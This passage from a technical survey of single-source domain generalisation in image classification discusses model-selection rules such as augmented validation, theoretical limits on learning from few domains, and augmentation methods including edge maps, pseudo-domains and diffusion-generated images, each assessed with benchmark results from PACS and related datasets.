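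Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random draws of each method's settings for each held-out domain. They set aside 20% of every domain for choosing between networks and used the rest for training or for the final test. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

| Selection rule | ERM on PACS | ERM on Office-Home | ERM on DomainNet | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best specialised method, average of seven |
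|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 85.7 | 67.5 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 83.3 | 67.3 | 40.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 87.1 | 67.1 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No specialised method beat ERM's average by a full point under any selection rule, and some did much worse on particular datasets. On DomainNet with source validation, Group DRO scored 33.7%, 7.5 points below ERM.

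ERM also beat the best results published until then, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within DomainBed, because most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the older methods might also improve with a larger network and better tuning.

Source validation gave a higher average accuracy than leave-one-domain-out validation for all nine methods. This is surprising because leave-one-domain-out validation is closer to the real test, which also uses a domain left out of training. About 80% of the difference for ERM comes from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 52.0% with source validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. On Office-Home and DomainNet, the results under the two rules differ by less than half a percentage point.

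A search of 20 random draws can miss a method's best settings. The chance that at least one draw falls among the best 10% of settings is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, but for the best 1% it is only 18%. A specialised method that works well only in a narrow range of settings could therefore look no better than ERM. This counts partly against the method, because a user without target data would also have difficulty finding that range.

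#### What later work changed

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, tried to improve on source validation. They prove that forcing the classification error on the sources below a lower limit can never reduce, and may increase, the smallest achievable difference between source and target features. Their rule therefore selects the network with the lowest value of

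$$0.8 \times \text{classification loss} + 0.2 \times \text{difference between domains},$$

measured on held-back source images. They tested it in DomainBed with twelve specialised methods. It chose a better network than source validation for seven of the twelve on PACS and for eight of the twelve on VLCS (multi-source).

Seven improvements out of twelve is about what chance would give. The average accuracy across the twelve PACS results was also slightly lower with the new rule (84.0%) than with source validation (84.4%), because the losses were larger than the gains. On VLCS the average rose by about half a percentage point. The rule can't be used with a single source, because it needs at least two source domains to compare.

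The finding about ERM has held up only partly. *ODP-Bench* stated in 2025 that no algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ERM, although it cites DomainBed as part of the evidence. In 2026, *PAPT++* reported multi-source Office-Home results with ResNet-50 of 67.0% for ERM, 70.1% for SAGM and 72.4% for its own method. SAGM, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, seems to have gained about three points over ERM without generated images. *ERM++* showed that plain training could also be improved, so the ERM of 2020 is no longer the right baseline.

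### Augmented validation

With a single source, source validation is the only one of the three rules that can still be used, but it measures accuracy on the source domain rather than on unseen domains. Efthymiadis and colleagues propose *augmented validation*, which alters the held-back source images so that they no longer look like the source. A network gets a high selection score if it still classifies the blurred, recoloured and distorted photographs correctly.

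They took all 76 augmentations from an existing software library, ImgAug, so that they could not favour ones that suit a particular benchmark. The library sorts them into ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather. Each held-back image gets one random augmentation from each group, so $n$ images become $10n$. If $a_{i,g}$ is the augmentation drawn for image $i$ from group $g$, the selection score is

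$$V_A(h) = \frac{1}{10n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{g=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[h(a_{i,g}(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

For the PACS photographs, $n$ is 167, which gives 1,670 altered images. Efthymiadis and colleagues create this set once and use it for every network.

Many methods also train on augmented images, and a network will do well on alterations it has trained on. To avoid validating on those same alterations, Efthymiadis and colleagues split the ten groups in half. They train with one half and validate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two validation scores. After choosing the settings, they train a final network with all ten groups.

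#### Results

They tested the rule on seven dataset-backbone pairs, using more than 4,500 trained networks. The candidates were ERM and variants of their own method, which differ in whether they use edge maps, augmented images or both. They used each selection rule to pick one of these candidates and a learning rate. The table gives the target accuracy of the network selected with each rule. The results are from 2024 and use a single source, which for Camelyon17 is three hospitals pooled together.

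| Dataset and backbone | Source validation | Augmented validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ViT-Small | 68.70 | 74.48 | 75.68 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 51.75 | 65.85 | 66.19 |
| Mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 52.98 | 57.35 | 57.89 |
| Mini-DomainNet, AlexNet | 39.82 | 48.85 | 49.10 |
| NICO++, ResNet-18 (not pretrained) | 26.86 | 29.12 | 29.12 |
| Digits, LeNet (not pretrained) | 72.51 | 82.61 | 83.83 |
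| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 78.73 | 93.56 | 94.47 |

Augmented validation beat source validation on all seven pairs and reached at least 98% of the oracle accuracy on each. Average accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher than under source validation, a relative gain of 15.4%.

This gain depends on the candidates. Several of the variants train on augmented images or edge maps, which greatly improves accuracy on sketches but barely changes it on ordinary photographs. A rule that can detect this improvement can therefore pick a much more accurate model for sketches. The gain would be much smaller if the candidates were all about equally good on the target.

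Source validation works poorly on PACS partly because the validation set is too small and too easy. It has 167 photographs, so each one changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and good networks classify nearly all of them correctly. With ViT-Small (a transformer, pretrained on ImageNet), seven variants tied for first place, and the 68.70% in the table is their average. Efthymiadis and colleagues tested whether augmented validation works better only because its set is ten times larger. Using ResNet-18 on PACS, they altered each image once instead of ten times, and the smaller set still predicted target accuracy much better than the unaltered one.

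They also compared four published methods (SagNet, SelfReg, L2D and ACVC) with ERM and their own method. Source validation accuracy had a weak negative correlation with target accuracy, while augmented validation accuracy had a strong positive one. Choosing models by augmented validation accuracy instead of source validation accuracy raised target accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and 7.3 on Mini-DomainNet.

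The negative correlation comes from only six methods. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so a weak one is compatible with no relation. The result is good evidence that source validation can't rank these methods, but not that high source accuracy predicts low target accuracy.

The benefit is much smaller when tuning a single method. Efthymiadis and colleagues fixed one variant and tuned only its learning rate. Augmented validation improved accuracy by 1.0 point over source validation, or 1.6% in relative terms. When they instead tuned the weight of the edge maps in the loss, the improvement was 2.3 points, or 3.9%. The larger improvement makes sense because a badly chosen learning rate also hurts accuracy on the source, whereas edge maps help mainly on other domains.

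They repeated the tuning for two more variants, which gives 21 comparisons each for the learning rate and the edge-map weight. For the learning rate, augmented validation beat source validation by an average of 0.7 points, but did slightly worse in six of the 21 comparisons. For the edge-map weight, the average gain was 3.4 points, but two thirds of the total gain came from PACS with ResNet-18.

#### When augmented validation misleads

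Augmented validation overrates a method that has trained on the same alterations. It overrated ACVC, and Efthymiadis and colleagues suspect this was because ACVC's training augmentations overlap with those in the validation set. They could have applied the two-fold procedure to ACVC but didn't. When they skipped the procedure for their own variants, the validation scores were also too high for the variants that train on augmentations.

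The procedure roughly doubles the training time. It validates two networks that each trained on half the augmentations, but the final network trains on all of them, so no unseen augmentations remain to test it on. This leaves a small gap, because one has to assume that settings that work with five groups of augmentations also work with ten.

A more basic limitation is that the alterations must resemble the shifts in the target. A method better on sketches may improve mostly on the edges group, which has only a tenth of the weight. Suppose it gains 20 points on that group and loses 3 on each of the other nine. Its augmented validation accuracy changes by $(20 - 27)/10 = -0.7$ points, so the rule rejects it, even though it may be the best choice for sketches.

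The artistic and edges groups suit PACS, whose targets are paintings, cartoons and sketches. Efthymiadis and colleagues didn't pick them for that reason, but people who write augmentation libraries and people who build benchmarks probably have similar ideas about how pictures can differ. NICO++ is a harder case because some of its domains differ in setting, such as grass or water, and blurring or recolouring a photograph doesn't change the setting. On NICO++, augmented validation was 0.1 to 0.2 points worse than source validation at choosing a learning rate. It chose the same variant as the oracle, but apparently from only three.

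### Does NICO++ leave less to gain from oracle selection?

If target accuracy varies a lot with settings unrelated to the method, such as the learning rate, researchers can gain a lot by secretly tuning on the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that concept shift increases this variation, because inconsistent labels disturb training. NICO++ should therefore be a fairer benchmark, with less to gain from oracle selection.

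The learning-rate experiments by Efthymiadis and colleagues are an independent check with single sources. The table shows how much higher target accuracy was when they chose the learning rate by oracle selection instead of source validation. The ranges cover three variants of their method and, for PACS and Mini-DomainNet, two backbones.

| Dataset | Gain from oracle selection (points) |
|---|---|
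| PACS | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| Digits | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| NICO++ | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Oracle selection has the least room to improve accuracy on NICO++, as Zhang and colleagues would expect, but low concept shift may not be the reason. With ResNet-18, the gain on Mini-DomainNet was also at most 0.5 points, although its domains differ in style, as in PACS. In DomainBed's multi-source results, oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 1.4 points on PACS and 0.4 on DomainNet, and lowered it by 0.4 on Office-Home.

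The amount of validation data seems a better explanation. PACS has 167 validation photographs, the digits have 1,000 validation images and Mini-DomainNet has 6,497. With thousands of images, source validation can at least identify a good learning rate reliably. The comparison with NICO++ is imperfect because its networks started from random weights and scored only about 26%, and the choice was among nine learning rates instead of 33.

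Choosing between methods remains a problem even with a large validation set. On Camelyon17, which has by far the most images, selecting by source validation led to plain ERM, which scored 15.7 points below the oracle.

### What unlabelled target images would add

Sometimes a user has unlabelled images from the target domain, which allow a more direct way to choose between trained networks.

Average thresholded confidence is a simple way to predict a network's accuracy on unlabelled images. Suppose a network labels 95% of held-back photographs correctly. The threshold is the confidence level that 95% of those photographs exceed. If 60% of the unlabelled sketches exceed it, the predicted accuracy on sketches is 60%. Other methods measure how often separately trained networks agree, or whether a network's label stays the same when the image is slightly altered.

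*ODP-Bench* (multi-source, 2025) tests ten such methods by how well they rank trained networks by accuracy. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy is above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Nine of the ten were effective on NICO++, five on PACS, five on Office-Home and two on DomainNet. Average thresholded confidence was the only method effective on all four, with correlations from 0.71 on PACS to 0.97 on NICO++.

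These results probably overstate how useful the methods would be for tuning. For each test, the networks to be ranked came from two backbones, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. A network that starts from CLIP's weights may differ from one pretrained on ImageNet by many points, which is easier to detect than the effect of a slightly better learning rate. The experiments also didn't include any single-source networks, which may be more overconfident on the target.

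### How recent single-source papers report selection

Efthymiadis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier published result from a selection process like theirs, which used augmented validation to choose both the learning rate and the variant automatically. *PAPT++*, from 2026, says that target data played no part in training or model selection. Its implementation details give one value for each setting, such as 0.002 for the weight on difficult images and eight rounds of generation, but don't explain how these values were chosen.

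Taken at face value, this rules out oracle selection, but it doesn't specify which rule was used instead. The values appear to be the same for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, which leaves less room for tuning to any one target. Still, a weight of 0.002 is not an obvious first guess. If someone tried several values and looked at the benchmark scores, even once, some knowledge of the targets entered the method.

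The baselines in the same paper give an idea of how much the unreported choices can matter. CORAL and MMD match features between source domains, and Group DRO reweights source domains. With one source there is nothing to match or reweight, so the DomainBed versions of all three should reduce to ERM.

| Method (single-source, ResNet-50) | Office-Home, average | PACS, average | PACS, photo source |
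|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 | 66.9 | 48.1 |
| CORAL | 54.5 | 64.6 | 45.9 |
| MMD | 54.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |
| Group DRO | 54.2 | 65.2 | 42.0 |

On Office-Home the four methods agree closely, and CORAL and ERM have identical accuracies for every source. On PACS their average accuracies differ by up to 2.3 points, and their accuracies with photographs as the source differ by up to 6.1 points. Unless somebody adapted the methods to one domain, these differences must come from random seeds, settings or code. By comparison, PAPT++ is 2.5 points ahead of its predecessor in the same PACS results.

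## Why one source domain is not enough, and how augmentation fills the gap

Many labelling rules can fit the same source images perfectly and still disagree about images from another domain. A researcher needs an assumption from outside the source data to choose among these rules. Most single-source methods supply that assumption through the augmentations they use.

### Two worlds with the same source data

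Suppose the source domain contains photographs of dogs (class 0) and guitars (class 1). All the dogs are furry and all the guitars have varnished wood. Let $s$ be the class that an object's shape indicates and $t$ the class that its texture indicates. Then $s = t = y$ for every source image, where $y$ is the label.

The target domain consists of carved wooden dogs and guitars covered in fake fur, so $t = 1 - s$. A wooden dog belongs to class 0 in world A, where the labels follow shape, and to class 1 with the other wooden things in world B, where they follow texture. World B would be the real one if the person who labelled the source was sorting objects by material.

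The source data are identical in the two worlds, so training gives the same classifier $h$ in both. On any target image, $h(x)$ equals either $s$ or $1-s$, which makes it right in exactly one world. Its target accuracies therefore satisfy

$$A_{\text{A}}(h) + A_{\text{B}}(h) = 100\%.$$

A classifier that scores 90% in world A scores 10% in world B. The two scores add up to 100%, and more source photographs, a larger network or better source validation can't change that total. Unlabelled target images can't change it either, because they also look the same in both worlds. But if these are the only two possible worlds, one labelled photograph of a wooden dog is enough to tell them apart.

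Within each world, a single rule labels both source and target, so there is no concept shift. A benchmark without concept shift can therefore still leave the right rule undetermined.

In a more realistic target, the cues conflict on only a share $q$ of the images. If the classifier labels all the others correctly, its accuracies in the two worlds add up to $2 - q$, so at least one is no higher than $1 - q/2$. If the cues conflict on 20% of the images, the classifier scores 90% or less in at least one world. With more than two classes, the sum can be lower, because a prediction can be wrong in both worlds.

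The *cue-conflict* images of Geirhos and colleagues are much like the wooden dogs. Each combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and has both a shape label and a texture label. Efthymiadis and colleagues (single-source, 2024) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on 500 ordinary photographs from each of 16 classes, and tested it on these images. They could move its answers towards the shape labels by giving more weight to edge maps in training, testing or both. According to earlier work they cite, people reach 95.9% accuracy on the shape labels. Where the two labels differ, at most 4.1% of people's answers can match the texture label, so people would score very poorly by the standard of world B.

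### How many domains the worst case needs

A second source domain can help because cues that point to the same label in one domain may point to different labels in another. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of source domains a learner needs in the worst case.

Their theorem concerns *excess error*, a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, measured over the whole population of domains. Let $R_E$ be the smallest average excess error that any learning method can guarantee with $E$ source domains, whatever the population. Then

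$$R_E \;\ge\; c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{E\,h},\; \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of different possible inputs and $c$ is a positive constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The number $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the labels in a domain are from random coin tosses. The limit holds even with unlimited data from every source domain.

This is like estimating the bias of a coin. Each domain is one draw of a random labelling, and the learner has to recover the rule behind the draws. With more images from the same domain, the learner can describe that draw more precisely, but it doesn't get another draw. Halving the limit takes two to four times as many domains, depending on $h$.

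The theorem has several assumptions:

- There are two labels.
- Source and test domains are independent draws from one population.
- All domains share the same $m$ possible inputs.
- The learner's set of classifiers includes the best one and is flexible enough to label the $m$ inputs in every possible way. Its flexibility, the *VC dimension* $V$, is the largest number of points for which this is possible, so $V \ge m$.
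- There are at least $V$ source domains.

The last condition is awkward for benchmarks, because deep networks have enormous VC dimensions and PACS has four domains. With a single source the theorem is empty if taken literally, since $E = 1$ forces $m = 1$ and the limit is then zero. It still has a consequence for one source, though. A learner with $V$ domains could ignore all but one of them, so no method can guarantee less error with one domain than with $V$. Setting $E = m = V$, with $V$ at least 2, gives

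$$R_1 \;\ge\; R_V \;\ge\; \frac{c}{2}.$$

Adding more images from the single source can't bring the guaranteed error below this level. The two-world argument leads to the same conclusion and shows that the classifier's error is at least 50% in one of the worlds, even though a perfect rule exists in both.

Neither result implies that single-source generalisation must fail on PACS. According to the theorem, every learning method does badly on some population of domains, but that population may look nothing like paintings and sketches. One source could be enough if labels follow shape in every domain and the training method happens to favour shape. The difficult cases in the proof also involve concept shift, where labels vary between domains, and PACS presumably has little of it. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their theorem predicts the failure of future algorithms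 on existing benchmarks.

Their experiments are easier to relate to ordinary training. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain has its own randomly chosen relation between colour and label, and tested on a domain where colour gives no information about the label. A quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so a classifier that reads the digit perfectly scores 75%.

| Source domains | ERM | IRM |
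|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.97 | 55.00 |
| 6 | 71.35 | 59.10 |
| 10 | 72.26 | 66.85 |
| 48 | 73.86 | 72.19 |
| 192 | 74.37 | 72.87 |

Even ERM comes close to the ceiling when it pools many domains, because the random relations between colour and label roughly cancel and colour stops being a useful clue. With four domains, they may by chance not cancel. IRM, the specialised method, does worse than ERM at every number of domains in the table. More than half of ERM's gain comes from going from four domains to six, so in an easy case a few well-spread domains can provide most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues didn't try this with PACS or Office-Home because no single setting, such as an angle of rotation, can generate more of their domains.

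### Perturbing images within a distance of the source

Augmentation aims to provide the missing domains artificially. Volpi and colleagues, as described earlier, train against the worst distribution within some distance of the source, measured in the network's features. Since this worst distribution is hard to find, they replace the limit on distance with a penalty. For a source image $x$ with label $y$, they look for an altered image

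$$x^{+} = \arg\max_{x'}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\big\|z(x') - z(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $z(x)$ stands for the features and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The computer starts from $x$ and repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that increases the expression in brackets. It adds the result to the training set with the original label, trains for a while, and then looks for new difficult images.

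The penalty is meant to keep the class the same, but it measures distance in the network's own features. If the network mostly responds to texture, an image with a new texture will be far away, while one with a slightly distorted shape may be close, so the method can preserve the wrong cue. The outside assumption therefore lies in the features, which in a pretrained network come largely from pretraining.

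Heidari and colleagues report that this method, ADA, averages 37.8% on PACS with photographs as the source (ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet). The two published ERM baselines for the same test are 33.65% and 38.90%, so there is no clear gain. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph probably don't produce images much like cartoons. ADA does better on digits, with 54.6% against 49.3% for ERM (MNIST source, a small LeNet network).

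In 2020, Qiao and colleagues tried to address this limitation by moving the artificial domains further from the source. Their method, M-ADA, uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Once trained on the source, it reconstructs source-like images well and unfamiliar ones poorly. M-ADA adds the reconstruction error to the expression it maximises. This favours images whose pixels differ from those of the source, while the feature penalty still keeps their features close.

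M-ADA then uses the artificial domains in a *meta-learning* scheme, which means that the training process rehearses the move to a new domain. A trial step on the source gives temporary weights,

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; S),$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\eta$ the step size. The real update also takes account of how these temporary weights perform on the $K$ artificial domains $S_k^{+}$:

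$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[L(\theta; S) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\hat\theta; S_k^{+})\Big].$$

It thus favours steps that improve accuracy on both the source and the artificial domains. In the digits comparison by Heidari and colleagues, M-ADA averages 59.5%, 4.9 points above ADA. But the benefit depends on the artificial domains. If they all keep the misleading texture, the model can reach low loss on them without relying on shape.

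### Changing texture and keeping shape

A more direct approach is to damage texture on purpose. *Random convolution* (RandConv) replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch around it, using random weights that stay the same across the image. The dog may turn purple and streaky, but its outline usually survives because the patches inside it still differ from those outside. The images keep their original labels, so during training shape remains a reliable cue to the label while texture does not. In the example above, these images serve as artificial evidence for world A.

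L2D, from 2021, trains a separate module to restyle each source image so that it complements the source while keeping its meaning. The classifier trains on both versions. L2D balances variety against consistency using mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. In the comparison by Heidari and colleagues, it averages 52.5% on PACS with photographs as the source, 14.7 points above ADA with the same ResNet-18 backbone.

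The edge-map method of Efthymiadis and colleagues relies less on chance. It finds places where brightness changes sharply, thins these into lines, applies a threshold, and deletes small isolated pieces. This produces a white-on-black or black-on-white outline with almost no texture and often less background. During training, the geometry and threshold vary randomly, so the network does not see the same outline every time.

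The same network trains on the original image and on its edge map, with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{edges}}.$$

At test time, the method can also classify both a target image and its edge map. If it gives a class probability $p_I$ from the image and $p_S$ from the edge map, it scores that class as $p_I^{\,w}\,p_S^{\,1-w}$ and chooses the class with the highest score. The main version uses $w = 0.75$, which gives the image more weight than the edge map. This method makes the preference for shape explicit, unlike an adversarial search.

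### Imitating several sources

Two recent methods treat groups of augmented images as separate domains. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (Enomoto, 2025) turns one source into several *pseudo-domains* and trains on them with algorithms designed for several real sources. The pseudo-domains can come from general augmentations or from transformations that imitate PACS, namely artistic style transfer, photo-to-cartoon conversion and edge detection.

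With a ResNet-50 trained on one source domain, ERM averaged 50.6% over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita (the collection of wildlife photographs) and over all choices of source. The best ordinary augmentation, IPMix, averaged 55.2%, and the best combination of augmentation and multi-source algorithm averaged 55.9%. So most of the gain came from the augmentation, and the multi-source algorithm added less than a point. With a vision transformer, the best combination averaged 62.0%, against 60.5% for IPMix.

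Enomoto also tested whether pseudo-domains can replace real ones, by comparing images from one domain, supplemented with pseudo-domains, with the same number of images from three real domains. With real domains, more data consistently improved the results. With pseudo-domains, the results depended heavily on the source domain, and adding more images from that domain didn't reliably make up for a poor source. For some sources, though, pseudo-domains gave better results than the real domains.

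The bi-level method of Heidari and colleagues, from 2026, is more elaborate. It makes five artificial domains by applying three alterations to each source image, such as rotation, translation and shear for a geometric domain. A small additional network, the *prompt encoder*, looks at a batch of images from one domain and outputs two lists of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. These adjust the classifier's features $z$ according to

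$$\tilde z = \gamma \odot \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

Training alternates between two levels. At the inner level, the classifier learns to classify source images and to keep its predictions stable under small disturbances. At the outer level, the prompt encoder learns to reduce the loss on the artificial domains, taking into account how its changes would affect the classifier's next step. Heidari and colleagues separate the levels because they think training them jointly would reduce the method to ordinary augmentation.

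With a ResNet-18, their method averages 65.3% on PACS when trained on photographs, 82.7% on digits, and 28.3% on DomainNet when trained on real images. The previous best method in their comparison, AdvST, scored 64.1%, 80.1% and 27.1%. On PACS, the lead on each target is smaller than or similar to the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The average lead is 1.2 points on both PACS and DomainNet, but results vary much less between runs on DomainNet.

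The method may also use target data at test time. Its prediction formula includes the features of a whole batch. If that batch consists of target images, as the formula suggests, the method adapts to unlabelled target data in the same general way as ITTA. This may be useful in practice, but ordinary single-source methods don't have this advantage.

### General robustness or a match with the test?

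Heidari and colleagues compare single-source generalisation to a lottery, in which methods do well on targets that resemble the augmented source and badly on others. They give this as a reason for their design but don't measure it separately, though other experiments allow a partial test.

Efthymiadis and colleagues (2024) tested their edge-map method on PACS with different parts added and removed. The table gives results for an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, with photographs as the only source. "Augmentations" means the ImgAug alterations they also use for validation.

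| Version | Average | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.46 | 54.30 | 37.27 | 38.80 |
| Grey edge maps in training | 51.75 | 58.35 | 41.19 | 55.71 |
| Black-and-white edge maps in training | 57.89 | 58.47 | 48.21 | 67.00 |
| The same, and edge maps in testing | 59.02 | 59.10 | 49.54 | 68.41 |
| Augmentations only | 58.15 | 63.10 | 48.46 | 62.91 |
| Augmentations and edge maps in training | 60.50 | 63.23 | 50.62 | 67.66 |
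| Full method, with edge maps also in testing | 60.97 | 63.62 | 50.80 | 68.50 |
| Separate networks for images and edge maps | 53.34 | 57.52 | 44.79 | 57.70 |

Training with edge maps raises average accuracy from 43.46% to 57.89%, even when the network is tested only on ordinary target images. The gain is 28 points on sketches, 11 on cartoons and 4 on art, as one would expect if the benefit depends on how closely the target resembles a line drawing.

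Comparing the two kinds of edge map supports the same reading. Grey edge maps contain at least as much information about shape, but black-and-white ones look more like the PACS sketches and do 11 points better on them. Alternatively, the threshold may make the network rely more on shape by removing faint texture and background. The seven-point advantage on cartoons fits either explanation.

General augmentations alone give 58.15%, slightly more than edge maps alone. Training with both gives 60.50%, far less than if their separate gains of more than 14 points each had added up. The network seems to learn mostly the same thing from both, perhaps because the augmentations already include several edge filters. The poor result for separate networks shows that adding a second prediction based on shape helps less than training one network to give the same label to a photograph and its outline.

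If edge maps mainly provided general robustness, they should also help on shifts that don't involve style. Efthymiadis and colleagues tested this on NICO++. The next table compares the same two steps on both datasets, with edge maps used in both training and testing.

| Step | PACS, pretrained AlexNet | NICO++, ResNet-18 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.46 | 23.8 |
| Gain from adding edge maps | 15.56 | 2.2 |
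| Further gain from augmentations | 1.95 | 1.3 |

Edge maps contribute seven times as much on PACS, while the further gain from augmentations is similar. We would expect this if edge maps matched PACS. However, the comparison is confounded because the networks, pretraining and number of classes all differ, and a network that is right only a quarter of the time may be unable to benefit much from anything.

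The gain on NICO++ shows that the method is useful for more than drawings. Efthymiadis and colleagues see it as confirmation that edge maps also protect against misleading textures in natural images. But a more varied training set can also reduce overfitting and improve accuracy on the source domain. Without the matching source accuracies, it is hard to tell how much of the 2.2 points comes from robustness to a change of context.

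Enomoto's experiments provide a better comparison because they use the same backbone and learning algorithm on every dataset. These are his results for ERM with a ResNet-50, averaged over sources.

| Training images | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 56.3 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 32.2 |
| Source and two IPMix pseudo-domains | 63.4 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 36.6 |
| The same, with style, cartoon and edge pseudo-domains | 69.9 | 64.9 | 55.4 | 31.1 |

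Imitating the PACS domains adds 6.5 points on PACS and almost nothing on VLCS or Office-Home. On Terra Incognita it lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, to slightly below plain ERM. The pattern holds for the two other learning algorithms in this comparison and for both backbones, with PACS accuracy rising by 4.6 to 7.0 points and Terra Incognita accuracy falling by 2.4 to 6.6. Perhaps edge detection fails to pick out animals in dark or cluttered photographs, or the network learns to ignore coat patterns that distinguish species. Enomoto concludes that evaluating on PACS alone could favour methods that handle only changes of style.

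However, the augmentation does not have to match the target style as closely as edge detection matches sketches. Enomoto left out the transformation closest to the target in each PACS test, for example edge detection when testing on sketches. PACS accuracy rose anyway, so training on some styles must have helped with others. This is real generalisation, but it seems limited to changes of style.

Even among changes of style, the size of the gain depends on the dataset. In Heidari and colleagues' comparisons, replacing MixUp, a simple augmentation, with their own method raises accuracy from 23.2% to 69.5% on PACS sketches, but only from 26.0% to 31.9% on DomainNet sketches. Both targets are sketches, so a match in style can't explain the whole difference. DomainNet has 345 classes, but its source domain also has about a hundred times as many photographs as the one in PACS. Some of the gains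 on PACS may come from preventing the network from overfitting to the 1,500 photographs in the source domain.

Enomoto's method also gains less when the source dataset is large. When he trained on ImageNet and tested on variants of it, including sketches and damaged images, his method averaged 37.2% on the shifted sets and IPMix averaged 36.9%. His method was ahead by less than two points on six of the seven sets and behind by 2.4 points on the other.

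### Is a preference for shape a reasonable assumption?

A defender of edge maps can accept the two-world argument and reply that world B is not worth preparing for. Efthymiadis and colleagues point out that domain generalisation tacitly assumes that people can recognise the target images. People made the labels, and they recognise a dog in a pencil sketch mainly by its outline. An artist who draws a dog also wants other people to recognise it. A training method that favours outlines builds in knowledge about the task, much as a convolutional network builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

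I expect this reply is right for PACS, because its labels name kinds of object and almost nobody would call a wooden dog a guitar. The two-world argument then shows only that the knowledge has to come from somewhere, which is not a reason to avoid using it.

The reply is weaker for other tasks, such as sorting fabrics, types of wood or tissue samples, where texture may matter more than outline. An augmentation that destroys texture can also destroy the evidence for the label, and it is then a mistake to keep the original label on the altered image.

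A particular way of teaching a network about shape may not help, even where people recognise objects by shape. People can name the animals in Terra Incognita, yet accuracy there fell when Enomoto added pseudo-domains that emphasise outlines. In NICO++, a dog on grass and a dog on sand both have the shape and texture of a dog, and the network has to learn which part of the picture matters. A bias towards shape does little to help it separate the outline of a dog from that of a fence behind it.

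### What an image generator adds

Text-to-image generators add far more outside knowledge than an edge filter does. PAPT, the method in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, creates new training images for a ResNet in several stages. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text description, or *prompt*.

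PAPT first adjusts an artificial word for each class until prompts containing it reproduce the source images well. It also keeps a list of styles, starting with styles described in words, such as watercolour, oil painting and pixelated images. It then learns a new artificial word for a style that differs from those on the list, while a second term in the loss keeps the object recognisable. It adds this style to the list and repeats the search. Finally, the classifier trains on the source images and generated images in all these styles.

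The ablation on PACS measures how much each part contributes. Each column is a source domain, and each number is an average over the other three domains. The model is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Generated images added to the source | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00 | 58.60 | 66.40 | 27.50 | 46.60 |
| From the prompt "a photo of a [class]" | 40.23 | 59.17 | 68.80 | 66.91 | 58.78 |
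| With learned class words and written styles | 55.55 | 68.87 | 71.56 | 69.36 | 66.34 |
| With one learned style as well | 58.72 | 69.00 | 75.61 | 77.55 | 70.22 |
| Full method | 62.12 | 69.84 | 78.57 | 80.34 | 72.72 |

With sketches as the source, plain generated photographs raise average accuracy from 27.50% to 66.91%, without any search for new domains at this stage. The classifier now has photographs to learn from, and they are one of its three target domains. They must also help with art or cartoons, because perfect accuracy on photographs alone could add at most 33 points to the average, and the gain is 39.

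With photographs as the source, the learned class words and the written styles together produce the largest gain, 15.3 points. One of the written styles is oil painting, and art paintings are a target domain. Across all four sources, about three quarters of the total gain appears before PAPT learns any style of its own. Replacing the initial styles with others, such as printmaking, line art and pastel, hardly changes the final average. But those are also artistic styles, so this doesn't test what would happen without knowledge of art.

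An image generator that can produce a watercolour dog on request must have learned about watercolours from its training images. Even if none of those images came from PACS, the generator brings domain contamination into the classifier's training, in addition to any from the classifier's own pretraining. The experiment is single-source only in the sense that the researchers themselves supplied one collection of labelled photographs or drawings.

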